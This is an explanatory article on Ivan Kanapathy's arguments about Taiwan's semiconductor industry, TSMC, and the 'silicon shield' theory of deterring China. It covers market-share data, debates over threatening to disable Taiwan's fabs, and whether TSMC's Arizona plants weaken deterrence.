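# Ivan Kanapathy on Taiwan's chip industry, TSMC and the "silicon shield"

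## Background to 2021: Taiwan's chip industry, the silicon shield and Kanapathy's career

Ivan Kanapathy is a former US Marine Corps officer who handled China and Taiwan policy at the White House from 2018 to 2021 and afterwards wrote about how to deter China from attacking Taiwan. Taiwan is a self-governing democracy that China claims as its own territory. Its factories make most of the world's most advanced computer chips, including those that artificial intelligence (AI) depends on. A popular theory, the "silicon shield", holds that this role in chip supply protects the island from attack. Kanapathy has said little about chips directly, but the silicon shield is a theory of deterrence, so his arguments about deterrence are relevant to it even where he does not mention it.

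### How companies make a leading-edge chip

A chip begins as a design. Engineers at a firm such as Nvidia or Apple use specialized software to lay out billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do a processor's calculations. Most such firms are "fabless", meaning they own no factory and pay another company to make their chips. American companies lead chip design by a wide margin, with about 69 percent of the world market in 2024, against about 17 percent for Taiwanese companies and 12 percent for Chinese ones, according to *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026). Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and is making Taiwan's case, though most of the book's figures come from market researchers and a state-funded Taiwanese institute.

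The design then goes to a fab, a chip factory. Machines there coat a disc of silicon, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive chemical, project part of the circuit pattern onto it, and etch or fill the areas the light has marked. They repeat this for each layer until the wafer carries many finished chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) has the most advanced fabs. It is a foundry, meaning it makes chips that other companies have designed.

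Chipmakers label each generation of the manufacturing process in nanometers (nm), or billionths of a meter, and a smaller number means a newer process with more tightly packed transistors. The number is no longer an actual measurement. The OECD's *The chip landscape* explains that below about 14 to 16 nm, the labels owe more to changes in transistor architecture and to marketing than to simple shrinkage. Taiwan's fabs rely on foreign suppliers for much of their equipment and materials. At 5 nm and below, a fab needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes them. Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, hold about 35 percent of the wider equipment market, by Tung's account, and four Japanese firms supply roughly three-quarters of the high-end light-sensitive chemicals.

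An AI accelerator, the kind of chip that trains and runs AI models, has three critical inputs, according to the research group Epoch AI: the processor, high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips that feed it data), and the advanced packaging that joins the two. The memory comes from SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. TSMC does most of the packaging, using a method called CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). TrendForce, a market-research firm in Taipei, estimated that TSMC could reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month of this packaging in 2026, out of an industry total of nearly 200,000.

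In 2025, AI demand strained the supply of chip packaging and memory more than fab capacity. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory that year, measured by value, but only about 12 percent of its production of advanced logic chips, which process data, according to Epoch AI. By April 2026 the newest fabs were also short of capacity, and TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) described companies competing for TSMC's 3 nm production.

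Ordinary packaging and testing is less concentrated. Taiwanese firms earned 49 percent of world revenue from it in 2024, Tung reports, down from at least 55 percent in 2021, while Chinese firms gained share. That figure covers mainly specialist contractors, so it excludes most of the advanced packaging that TSMC does in-house.

### What the market shares measure, and why TSMC leads

TSMC took 72.5 percent of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung came next with 5.9 percent, then SMIC, China's largest foundry, with 5.4 percent. Foundry revenue is the money companies earn by making chips for others. It excludes the processors that Intel makes for itself and nearly all memory chips, but includes what TSMC earns from its fabs abroad. In *Foundry 2.0*, an analysis for the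 research firm IDC, Zeng (2026) uses a broader definition that also counts the in-house production of non-memory chipmakers, and expects TSMC to have 44 percent in 2026.

In a war over Taiwan, the important figure is the share of chips made on the island itself, which neither percentage gives. By Tung's figures, more than 90 percent of TSMC's capacity was still in Taiwan in late 2025. Liu, in *Beyond the Silicon Shield*, cites US International Trade Commission estimates, published in 2023, that Taiwan had about 21 percent of the world's capacity for all types of chips but made about 92 percent of logic chips below 10 nm. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* still put Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at about 90 percent in 2026.

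Taiwan's lead is much smaller under broader definitions of an advanced chip. The OECD counts any logic process below 20 nm as advanced. By that definition, Taiwan's fabs could process 1.55 million wafers a month in September 2025 (converted to a standard 8-inch size), less than twice the 0.84 million in the United States. China could process only 0.39 million, but it is ahead of Taiwan in older logic processes. Some widely repeated numbers are wrong. *‘Silicon Shield’*, a podcast from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), says Taiwan makes 65 percent of the world's semiconductors, which looks like its share of the foundry market alone.

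In the 1970s, Taiwan's state-funded Industrial Technology Research Institute sent engineers to the United States to learn how to design and make chips. In 1987, the institute and the Dutch electronics company Philips set up TSMC, the first company to make only chips designed by other firms. This business model is part of the reason for TSMC's position. Because TSMC sold no chips of its own, customers could give it their designs without helping a competitor. By 2024, TSMC had 522 customers.

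Their orders paid for each new process. Apple's mattered most. Its spending at TSMC grew from about $2 billion in 2014 to about $24 billion in 2025, and for much of that decade it bought more than half of the first output of every new generation, according to MacRumors' *Rise of AI Is Corroding Apple's Influence Over TSMC* (2026). No rival had a customer willing to cover the early costs on that scale. Taiwan also has a dense cluster of suppliers and a large skilled workforce, which is why the Stimson Center expects most advanced production to stay there for the foreseeable future. The advantage has been self-reinforcing. TSMC's share of full-year foundry revenue rose from 55.4 percent in 2022 to 69.9 percent in 2025, according to Tung's tables.

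Rivals sometimes launch a new generation of chips before TSMC does. Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But launching a product is much easier than supplying most of an industry, and in the second quarter customers had booked all of TSMC's capacity at 3 nm and at 4 to 5 nm.

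### The silicon shield and its opposite

The theory is older than TSMC's dominance. Craig Addison, a journalist who had edited the magazine *Electronic Business Asia*, put it forward in a newspaper article, *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (2000), and then in a book, *Silicon Shield* (2001). Taiwan was then the third-largest producer of computer hardware, after the United States and Japan, and companies such as IBM, Dell and Hewlett-Packard relied on it for components and manufacturing. Jeremy Chiang, a Taiwanese researcher who appears in the USIP podcast, says that "silicon" in Addison's book meant this hardware trade, not TSMC or chipmaking. That reading goes a little far if applied to the article, which names TSMC and considers how losing a single chip plant would affect the world's computer supply. Still, Addison's case rested on how much Taiwan produced, and the modern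 version is stronger because it rests on chips that hardly anyone else can make.

The shield could work by either of two mechanisms, which people who invoke it often conflate. The first is that China holds back because an attack would cut off chips its own economy needs. Addison wrote that Beijing would have to "think long and hard", though the damage he described in 2000 fell mostly on American and Japanese companies. Andy Grove of Intel called the prospect "the computing equivalent of mutually assured destruction", according to the Taipei Times (2009). China's own dependence became a bigger part of the argument later. McKinney (2024) notes in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* that by 2021 both China and the United States relied on Taiwan's chips. China spent twice as much on semiconductors as on imported oil in 2020, according to Schell, Diamond and Ellis in *Washington,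 Taipei, and Beijing*, their introduction to a 2023 report from the Hoover Institution and the Asia Society. But that spending covers chips of every kind, many of which leave China again inside exported goods.

The other mechanism is that the United States and its allies would intervene to protect their own chip supply, and China, expecting this, would not attack. Addison thought the need for chips made American action "highly probable". He compared it to the Gulf War of 1991, which he attributed more to Kuwait's oil than to any wish to defend Kuwait. Washington sent two aircraft carrier groups toward Taiwan in 1996, after Chinese missile tests, and he took this as a sign that it would protect the island's exports. The article offers no evidence that exports influenced that decision.

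China's restraint and American intervention depend on different countries' needs. If China learned to make its own leading-edge chips, it would have less reason for restraint, but the Americans would need Taiwan as much as before. If the United States built enough fabs at home, it would have less reason to intervene, while China's reason for restraint would remain.

Under the opposite theory, the same facts make the industry a prize and give China a reason to attack. In 2021, the market-research firm IC Insights asked whether China would accept fairly short-term economic pain to control the largest part of the world's leading-edge capacity for years (quoted in Taipei Times, 2021). Schell and colleagues mention that the West's loss of the same capacity would also appeal to Beijing.

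In a 2022 interview, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, responded to the idea that China could capture the company's factories. The Taipei Times (2022) reported him as saying that an invasion would leave them "non-operable" and bring economic turmoil to both sides. His claim is credible because an occupier would still need machines and chemicals from Dutch, American and Japanese suppliers. However, it does not address the possible motive of depriving the West of chips, which ruined factories would also achieve, although China would lose that supply too.

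Most members of the working group behind the Hoover report did not believe that the chip industry gave Taiwan a meaningful shield. They expected China's leaders to base their decisions on goals far beyond semiconductors. If that is right, it also counts against the prize theory. The dispute over whether chips prevent a war or help cause one continued after 2022.

### Denial and punishment

Strategists distinguish two ways of deterring an attack. Deterrence by denial makes the attack likely to fail. If Taiwan has enough mines and anti-ship missiles to sink an invasion fleet, there is little point in sending one. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the attacker even if the attack succeeds, for instance through sanctions that continue long after the island has fallen.

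The restraint that the silicon shield is supposed to place on China is a form of deterrence by punishment. It is unusual because nobody has to carry out the threat; the fighting itself would stop the fabs. One proposal would have made the threat deliberate: Taiwan would announce that it would destroy its own chipmaking machinery if China invaded. McKinney names the silicon shield as one of the proposal's two inspirations. Intervention counts as denial if American forces arrive in time to defeat the invasion, and as punishment if outside help amounts only to sanctions afterwards. Punishment works only on a leader who would rather keep the economy whole than take the island, and outsiders can only guess at that preference. Denial mostly avoids this difficulty.

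### Kanapathy's career to 2021

Kanapathy was a naval flight officer who taught at TOPGUN, the US Navy's fighter weapons school. He also spent a year studying in Beijing and traveling in China, Taiwan and Southeast Asia. From 2014 to 2017, before he made policy on Taiwan's defense, he was a military attaché at the American Institute in Taiwan, the de facto US embassy. There, according to the 21st Century China Center's *Ivan Kanapathy*, he represented the Defense Department and advised senior Taiwanese officials on security.

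From March 2018 to July 2021 he served on the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defense policy for the president, as director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia and as deputy senior director for Asian affairs. *Ivan Kanapathy*, a staff profile from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington defense think tank, credits him with shepherding the most significant change in US policy toward China in four decades. Profiles of this kind are generous to their subjects, but Washington did give up on engagement with Beijing while he was on the council's staff. According to BGS, the consultancy he joined in November 2021, his portfolio also included technology and investment, which is the closest his official biographies come to mentioning the chip industry.

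After leaving government, he also became a non-resident senior associate in the China program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), according to a biography from USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China. He later returned to the National Security Council as senior director for Asia. His main texts on Taiwan are the article "Taiwan Doesn't Need a Formal U.S. Security Guarantee" (2022), the CSIS essay "The Collapse of One China" (2022) and the chapter "Countering China's Use of Force" in *The Boiling Moat* (2024), a book on Taiwan's defense edited by Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser.

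## 2022 to 2024: Kanapathy's case for deterring China, and the small part chips play in it

In June 2022, Kanapathy published *The Collapse of One China*, a CSIS brief. He argued that the diplomatic compromise that had kept the peace around Taiwan was breaking down, and that the United States should stop hedging and concentrate on deterrence. The brief does not mention TSMC or semiconductors. Two years later, he addressed the silicon shield by name, writing that chips will not deter an invasion but do deter a blockade.

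### The 2022 brief

The compromise rests on three policies that share the name "One China". Beijing claims Taiwan as part of its territory. Washington insists that any settlement be peaceful and follow the wishes of the people. The Kuomintang (KMT), the Taiwanese party more open to unification, holds to the "1992 Consensus". Under that consensus, Beijing tolerated the KMT's view that the one China was the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name. These positions overlapped just enough for everyone to put off the question of sovereignty. The United States and China also had a common enemy in Moscow, and after 1991 they found other shared interests.

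Kanapathy thinks the overlap is disappearing, mainly because of public opinion in Taiwan. Each generation there finds union with China less appealing, and Beijing's treatment of Hong Kong discredited the "one country, two systems" model it had proposed for Taiwan. The KMT can either drop the 1992 Consensus or keep it and gradually become irrelevant. Either way, Xi Jinping, China's leader, loses the last credible sign that Taiwan might one day join voluntarily.

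He expects this to push Xi toward force because the Communist Party's leaders are, he writes, intent on preserving their dictatorship, and that entails asserting control over all the territory China claims. His account of their motives does not include economic gain. Templeman, writing for Brookings (2026), also holds that the Party has always seen Taiwan as mainly an issue of sovereignty and regime legitimacy. Both are inferring the Party's motives, since nobody outside the leadership knows how Xi ranks his aims.

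China's military growth makes the political problem dangerous. During the 1996 crisis, China lacked the forces to take Taiwan. By 2022, Kanapathy writes, most American experts thought China could already invade Taiwan or soon would be able to.

He describes Xi as weighing the risk that an attack would fail and the harm it would bring to China. To raise the risk (deterrence by denial), he argues, Taiwan needs large numbers of mobile anti-ship missiles and shoulder-fired weapons to stop Chinese troops from capturing a port or airfield where reinforcements could land. To increase the harm (deterrence by punishment), Washington should state its resolve openly and prepare penalties in advance. Kanapathy blames the present danger on two decades of American caution, during which officials held back military help for Taiwan in pursuit of better relations with Beijing.

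His four recommendations are mostly about signaling and penalties:

1. American diplomats should stop reciting stock phrases about the One China policy. They should press Beijing to abandon its Anti-Secession Law of 2005, which authorizes force against Taiwan, and to point its missiles elsewhere.
2. The United States should publicize its military cooperation with Taiwan. More than 250 American delegations visited Taiwan's armed forces in 2018 and 2019, and the public heard little about them.
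3. President Biden should explicitly give top aides the authority "to sever or disrupt China's technology and energy supplies". He should also approve, in advance, full blocking sanctions on people and organizations that contribute to an attack, and allow officials to bar them and their families from the United States.
4. Biden and Congress should settle which measures short of armed conflict officials may use in a crisis, including covert operations in space, in cyberspace and under the sea.

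The recommendation on technology and energy is the most relevant to chips, and it is mainly about timing. Kanapathy believes that Western hesitation before the Ukraine war led Vladimir Putin to underestimate the response. Once the war began, Putin had to choose between his own political legitimacy and Russia's economy, and "predictably chose the former". Kanapathy concludes that threats have to reach Xi before he is similarly committed.

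But the example also suggests that if an autocrat predictably puts legitimacy ahead of prosperity, an economic threat may not restrain him even when it comes early. *Sunk Costs*, another CSIS publication, raises doubts about the threat's credibility. Beijing would plan on sanctions, and foreign companies would find it far harder to cut ties with China than they did with Russia. Advance authority lets a president impose sanctions faster, but it would not reduce their domestic cost.

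The technology that Washington cut off would presumably include chips and chipmaking tools, but that would be an American threat, separate from the silicon shield. The brief does not mention semiconductors, which shows that Kanapathy could make a complete case for deterring China without the shield. The omission is weak evidence that he thought chips unimportant, because he was writing a short document about steps that American officials could take soon, and they could not quickly change Taiwan's place in the chip industry.

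He also wrote two magazine articles in this period. *Foreign Policy* published "Taiwan Doesn't Need a Formal U.S. Security Guarantee" in April 2022, and he later cited it when arguing that Taiwan's military has the same task whether or not Washington has formally promised to help. In 2023, *Foreign Affairs* published "What It Will Take to Deter China in the Taiwan Strait", which he wrote with David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations.

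### Chips in *The Boiling Moat*

The gravest warning about chips in *The Boiling Moat* is in its second chapter, *Taiwan: The Stakes*, by Gabriel Collins, Andrew Erickson and Matt Pottinger. They argue that if China seized Taiwan's chip industry, the economic disruption could echo the devastation of the Second World War, according to AmCham Taiwan's review of the book (2024). Kanapathy's two chapters are about how Taiwan should defend itself, and he mentions chips only where they affect that defense.

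In *Countering China's Use of Force* (2024), Kanapathy puts military denial first. Taiwan should be able to hold off a landing for two months, one for the United States and its allies to decide and mobilize, and another for their forces to fight their way in. The weapons he wants within two years include more than 4,000 shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles and more than 200 vehicles that launch anti-ship missiles. But he writes that the prospect of American intervention deters China, "not Taiwan's defenses alone".

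Kanapathy brings up chips at one point in this chapter, when he considers what would happen if China bombarded and blockaded the island without landing troops. He expects that public outrage and the "acute shock to global electronics supply chains" would move the United States and others to intervene. Addison made a similar argument in 2000, but Kanapathy's version depends on Taiwan's missiles holding China off long enough. If China captured a working port or airport, he thinks other countries would be much more likely to accept the result.

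Kanapathy addresses the silicon shield directly in *Countering China's Gray-Zone Activities* (2024). The "gray zone" is coercion short of open combat, from propaganda and cyberattacks up to a blockade or a quarantine (a partial blockade of certain ships or goods). He writes that Taiwan's chip industry "will not deter invasion" because invading would be a political decision, and the Chinese Communist Party would already have planned for China's rapid economic separation from the free world. But he says the shield "does deter a lengthier but less aggressive" operation such as a blockade.

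An invasion is meant to settle the matter quickly. A blockade takes longer because it works only if Taiwan gives in, and while China waits, countries with few chips in stock turn against it. Kanapathy thinks China would try a blockade only if it expected Taiwan to leave it unchallenged and yield within weeks. The pressure he describes comes mainly from other countries' shortages, and very little from China's own need for chips.

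Kanapathy would have Taiwan "weaponize its semiconductor industry against China". In a partial blockade that left air traffic open, fabs could still export chips, which travel by plane. The government would stop technology exports to China and allow chip exports to approved countries on condition that the chips were not resold to China. As other governments began to condemn and sanction China, Taipei would rank their access to chips based on those actions. The ranking would matter because fabs would probably be running below capacity.

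A full blockade would require an airlift. Taiwan would take control of its airlines and fly chips to the Philippines, Japan or the Mariana Islands in exchange for humanitarian and other supplies. Kanapathy doubts that China could keep fighters in the air east of Taiwan around the clock, so it would have to either let the planes through or fire missiles at unarmed aircraft. The plan depends on working fabs, which he says cyberattacks, sabotage, missing parts, power shortages and departing staff could shut down. He suggests small nuclear reactors to power the fabs.

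Even by his own reasoning, this may add little protection. He considers a blockade unlikely unless China is also fully prepared to invade, so the shield works best against a blockade, the operation he worries about less. He also warns that the more Beijing loses faith in gray-zone pressure, the more it will favor force. He does not apply this to chips, but it seems to hold for them. If the fear of a chip shortage rules out a blockade, Beijing is left with inaction or invasion.

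His 2024 argument is also hard to reconcile with the 2022 brief. If the Party would invade only after accepting a break with the free world's economies, an American threat to cut off technology should deter it little more than losing Taiwan's chips would. Kanapathy does not discuss this. He could still see economic threats as useful alongside military denial, or against a slower operation that gives China time to reconsider.

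### Threatening to disable the fabs

*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) gives chips a much larger role than Kanapathy does. Its title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest. McKinney and Harris are more pessimistic than Kanapathy about the military balance, and argue that China could probably overrun Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with navy connections told them that China's forces aimed to succeed in 14 hours and expected the Americans and Japanese to need 24 to respond. That is one anonymous source describing a goal, and Kanapathy plans for a defense lasting two months. But if denial is failing, deterrence has to rely mostly on punishment.

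McKinney and Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chipmaking machinery. Chinese factories made only about 6 percent of the chips used in China in 2020, so losing TSMC would cripple China's high-tech industries in the middle of a war. To make the threat believable, they suggested an automatic trigger and a plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers. They thought the threat would be stronger if Taiwan also aimed missiles at chip plants in China, including one in Shanghai. Kanapathy, writing about attacks meant to shock the enemy, advised against striking Shanghai because it would raise the stakes and make China less likely to stand down.

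They never thought a threat to the fabs would be enough alone, so they combined it with sanctions, preparations for guerrilla resistance and the prospect that Japan, South Korea or Australia might build nuclear weapons. They also wanted Washington to assure Beijing that it had no plans to support Taiwan's independence. Kanapathy has little faith in such assurances and says Beijing regards them as insincere.

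Robert O'Brien, who had been national security adviser while Kanapathy was on the National Security Council staff, supported the idea. Sacks, Kanapathy's co-author, rejected it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* (2023). He argued that China wanted Taiwan before semiconductors existed and would want it just as much if the island were poor and agrarian. In his view, if China chose war, it would already have accepted the economic consequences, so neither the hope of gaining TSMC nor the prospect of finding it destroyed would change the decision. Sacks also thought the proposal helped Chinese propagandists, who were already accusing Washington of a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". He considered demolition unnecessary because the United States could stop the fabs by barring its companies from servicing and supplying their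 machines.

McKinney replied to the critics in 2024 that China's long-standing desire for Taiwan does not show that costs are irrelevant, because China has wanted Taiwan for 75 years and has not invaded. This is a fair reply, and Kanapathy would have trouble rejecting it, since his own brief describes Xi as weighing costs. They still disagree about how much chips matter. Sacks and Kanapathy consider chips too minor to change a decision to invade, and McKinney himself says the benefit of his approach is "on the margin" and hard to measure.

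McKinney also disputed the claim that captured fabs would be useless without foreign support. He argued that Chinese engineers might eventually get them working well enough, as they had with an older generation of lithography machines. Bloomberg had reported in May 2024 that ASML could shut down its extreme ultraviolet machines remotely. McKinney preferred this method, which he called a "soft kill", and thought it more credible than demolition, partly because a foreign company and the Dutch government were involved. But he noted that the signal has to reach Taiwan, and China could cut the island's 15 internet cables before invading.

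Kanapathy's blockade strategy and the threat to disable Taiwan's fabs would both use China's dependence on Taiwan's chips against it. Both lose force as that dependence shrinks, which is why McKinney worries about American export controls. But Kanapathy's strategy needs the fabs to keep running so that Taiwan can reward its friends. A threat to disable them is useful only against an invasion, and he expects chips to make no difference in that case.

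### Do chips invite an attack?

Some Chinese commentators have described TSMC as a prize. In June 2022, days before Kanapathy's brief appeared, the economist Chen Wenling, a former government research official, called for China to seize the company. McKinney cites this as evidence that influential people in China include TSMC in their calculations. *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan* (McCallion 2022) quotes Chen as saying that China should take TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. This complicates Kanapathy's proposal to prepare such sanctions in advance, because the threat could make the fabs look more valuable to Beijing. However, one economist's opinion is weak evidence of what China's leaders think.

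McCallion, of the think tank Defense Priorities, considers the fabs a poor reason to invade. Like Sacks, he thinks they would fail without foreign suppliers. He adds that fighting or a sudden shutdown could damage them, and that many engineers might leave or refuse to cooperate. He also thinks China's heavy spending on its own chip industry and its recruitment of Taiwanese engineers suggest that it does not expect to get the technology by conquest anytime soon.

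Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues in Townhall's *Whither the Silicon Shield* (2025) that Beijing is attracted by the prospect of depriving the United States of chips. He believes Beijing thinks that America depends more than China does on Taiwan's chip supply, so the threat of disruption intensifies its ambitions instead of restraining them. McCallion's earlier point about useless fabs doesn't address this, but McCallion also notes that the United States and China are the world's two largest chip markets and that both would suffer badly. Picarsic cites Chinese writings on legal pressure on Taiwan and economic integration with it, but no Chinese source for the idea that disruption is a motive.

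Kanapathy does not discuss this theory, and the motive he attributes to Beijing leaves little room for it. McCallion agrees that Beijing's political aims matter more than chips, but he draws the opposite conclusion about American policy. He regards invasion as China's last resort and fears that a rapid military buildup would persuade Beijing to attack before its chances got worse. He wants Washington to ease tensions and use the time to build chip plants elsewhere. Kanapathy thinks delay favors China, because its forces keep improving while Taiwanese opinion will keep moving away from unification whatever Washington does.

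## 2023 to 2026: whether TSMC's overseas plants and US export controls weaken deterrence

Kanapathy made his clearest statement about TSMC in *Europe-China Relations and Transatlantic Cooperation*, his written testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission on June 15, 2023. The testimony is mostly about Europe, and he brings up TSMC because Germany was promising subsidies to attract one of the company's fabs.

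Kanapathy wrote that Chinese propaganda portrayed TSMC's overseas plants as an effort to "hollow out" Taiwan's chip industry. He thought the reverse was true, because the plants "will not function without an ongoing exchange of talent, supplies, and information" with Taiwan. A country that hosts one therefore has more to lose from a war, and Beijing has to expect a stronger reaction. He used Germany as his example, but said that all of TSMC's overseas fabs depend on Taiwan in this way.

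He repeated the argument in person that day, according to the transcript in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Europe, the United States, and Relations with China* (2023). Commissioner Aaron Friedberg had suggested that Europe could help deter a war by credibly threatening heavy sanctions. Kanapathy wasn't sure that sanctions would matter if Beijing already expected a war to "crater the world economy" and had accepted the loss of semiconductors. He preferred "hard deterrence". But he thought a TSMC fab in Germany would help, because it would give another country "skin in the game" and so add political consequences to the economic ones.

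Friedberg replied that the same objection might apply to skin in the game, and the session ended before anyone could discuss it. His reply had merit, because a German stake can deter Beijing only through how Germany would respond, and Kanapathy had just told the commission that European countries were unlikely to send forces to the front lines. That leaves diplomacy, arms sales and the sanctions he had doubted. Kanapathy's argument is stronger for the United States and Japan, whose forces could affect the outcome.

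The exchange also shows him moving from his 2022 call for advance sanctions toward his 2024 doubts about chips and invasion. In his written testimony he still argued that firm European signals could complicate Xi's decision, but in the hearing he was openly skeptical of economic threats.

### Does a plant abroad raise or lower the host's stake?

The common objection to Kanapathy's claim is that a country with its own fabs has less reason to defend Taiwan. When Washington announced a large grant for TSMC's Arizona plants, GZERO Media's *TSMC gets billions to build in Phoenix* raised the possibility that moving production there would remove America's incentive to protect Taiwan, though an analyst it quoted thought this unlikely.

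Both effects can come from the same plant. It supplies chips that the host would otherwise lack in a war, but it is also an investment that a war could ruin. Which effect is larger depends on how well the plant would run without Taiwan. A small model makes the comparison explicit. It is only an illustration, not Kanapathy's own, and its numbers are invented:

Host's loss if Taiwan is cut off = L(1 − s(1 − d)) + dK

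Here L is what the host would lose if Taiwan were cut off and the host had no plant of its own, and s is the share of its chip needs that the plant covers in normal times. The plant's dependence on Taiwan, d, runs from 0 (a cutoff doesn't affect it) to 1 (a cutoff stops it completely). K is the value of the host's investment in the plant. In a cutoff, the plant still covers s(1 − d) of the host's needs, which reduces the loss from the shortage, but the host also loses dK, the part of its investment that stands idle.

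Suppose the plant covers 30 percent of the host's needs (s = 0.3) and the investment is worth a tenth of the original loss (K = 0.1L). The host's loss falls from L to 0.7L if the plant is fully independent, and to 0.9L if it is half dependent. If the plant stops completely, as Kanapathy's wording implies, the loss rises to 1.1L. The two effects cancel out at d = 0.75, so the plant raises the host's stake only if a cutoff would stop more than three-quarters of its output.

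The general condition is that d/(1 − d) must be greater than sL/K. A bigger plant doesn't necessarily change the threshold, which stays at 0.75 if both output and investment double. The threshold depends on how the loss that the plant's chips could prevent compares with the value of the investment. That comparison tends to favor the objection, because a chip shortage also stops the production of cars, phones and servers worth far more than the chips. In his testimony, Kanapathy cites a study's estimate that the annualized global loss from a Taiwan crisis would be more than $2 trillion. The host's K is also smaller than the headline cost of a plant, since TSMC usually provides most of the money. The host has at stake its subsidies and the jobs and businesses that grow up around the fab.

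The model does not account for changes over time. An overseas fab with spare parts and chemicals in stock might run normally for the first weeks of a blockade, stop when they run out, and recover later if the host country finds other suppliers. The model also assumes that a country with more to lose will do more for Taiwan, which may be wrong, since a government desperate for chips could press Taipei to give in. A plant at home would let that government go longer without Taiwanese chips. This is an argument for overseas fabs that does not depend on Kanapathy's premise.

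Analysts disagree about whether the United States should want a high stake in Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* recommends that Washington use its dependence on the island to argue for stability, both at home and with Beijing. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, treats the same dependence as a danger to the United States. On that view, an overseas plant that lowers the American stake is an advantage.

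### How much TSMC Arizona depends on Taiwan

TSMC's Arizona site is the most important test of whether overseas plants weaken deterrence, because China has more reason to fear intervention by the United States than by any other country. The German plant matters less. TSMC says it will use older processes to make chips for automotive and industrial customers, so it will not reduce Germany's need for leading-edge chips.

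TSMC planned to invest $65 billion in three Arizona fabs until March 2025, when it added $100 billion for three more fabs, two packaging plants and a research center, the Taipei Times reported. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chairman, C.C. Wei, announced another $100 billion, for a total of $265 billion. Most of this investment was still only planned in late 2026.

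| Arizona plant | Latest reported status |
|---|---|
| First fab (4 nm) | In commercial production since the fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Second fab (3 nm) | Built; TSMC was installing equipment in October 2026 and expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | Under construction in January 2026 |
| Fourth fab and a packaging plant | TSMC was applying for permits in January 2026 |
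| Probably four or more further plants, for 2 nm and newer processes and for packaging | Announced in July 2026 with no firm schedule |

The January details come from Focus Taiwan, the English service of Taiwan's Central News Agency. The October details come from Zhang's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language account of TSMC's third-quarter earnings call.

The model's s is still small. TSMC's plants abroad, including those in China and Japan, together had less than a tenth of its capacity in late 2025. One working fab in Arizona cannot replace much of what American companies buy from Taiwan. If that fab covered 10 percent of their needs and K stayed at 0.1L, it would raise the American stake once d passed 0.5.

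For AI accelerators, d is probably high, mainly because of packaging. In January 2026 TSMC was still seeking permission for its packaging plant in Arizona. Until that plant opens, processors from the Arizona fab must be packaged elsewhere, and most of the world's capacity for this belongs to TSMC in Taiwan. Wei told analysts in July that packaging was "so tight" that it was limiting his customers' growth, and that he welcomed a rival technology, Intel's EMIB-T, because it could meet some of the demand. An American fab that used Intel's packaging would be much less exposed to a blockade.

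Staff and suppliers are harder to judge. *TSMC's overseas expansion faces talent management gap, says co-COO Y.J. Mii* (Chen, 2026) reports Mii's concern about finding managers for the plants abroad. Three months earlier, Wei dismissed efforts to build rival clusters and called Taiwan's supply chain unmatched, according to *TSMC chairman dismisses rival cluster pushes, says Taiwan's supply chain remains unmatched* (Chen, 2026). Both remarks fit Kanapathy's claim but don't establish it. TSMC could prefer Taiwanese managers and suppliers and still be able to operate without them, and Wei has good reason to reassure people in Taiwan that the industry is staying.

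The word "function" in Kanapathy's testimony also covers both keeping an existing process running and moving to the next one. The Dutch, American and Japanese equipment makers could still reach Arizona during a blockade of Taiwan, so the 4 nm line could plausibly continue at reduced output. TSMC is bringing its 2 nm production up to volume in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, and Wei says developing a new process and reaching volume production takes five to seven years. Without the engineers in Taiwan, the Arizona plant would probably keep making chips on its existing processes while its technology aged. Kanapathy's claim is therefore strongest for packaging and future processes, and weakest for wafers on an established line.

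The expansion will weaken it further, because new fabs raise s and packaging plants in Arizona lower d, and both changes support the objection. But TSMC has commercial reasons to expand slowly. It expects starting up overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points over the next few years, up from nearly 2 points in 2026. It is also building 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan, compared with five or six abroad. In October, Wei said that TSMC was evaluating sites in Texas and discussing the use of capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip plant, but insisted that TSMC would have to run any such factory. In Japan, which also has forces near Taiwan, TSMC plans to start 3 nm production in 2028.

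### Taiwan's limits and Washington's pressure

Taiwan's government has tried to slow the transfer of technology by keeping the newest processes at home, and it once required chipmakers' overseas fabs to stay at least two generations behind those in Taiwan. The Taipei Times reported that in January 2025 the economics ministry said the government would no longer bar TSMC from investing in 2 nm production in the United States. Two months later, however, the minister said the company would not make its most advanced chips there in 2026.

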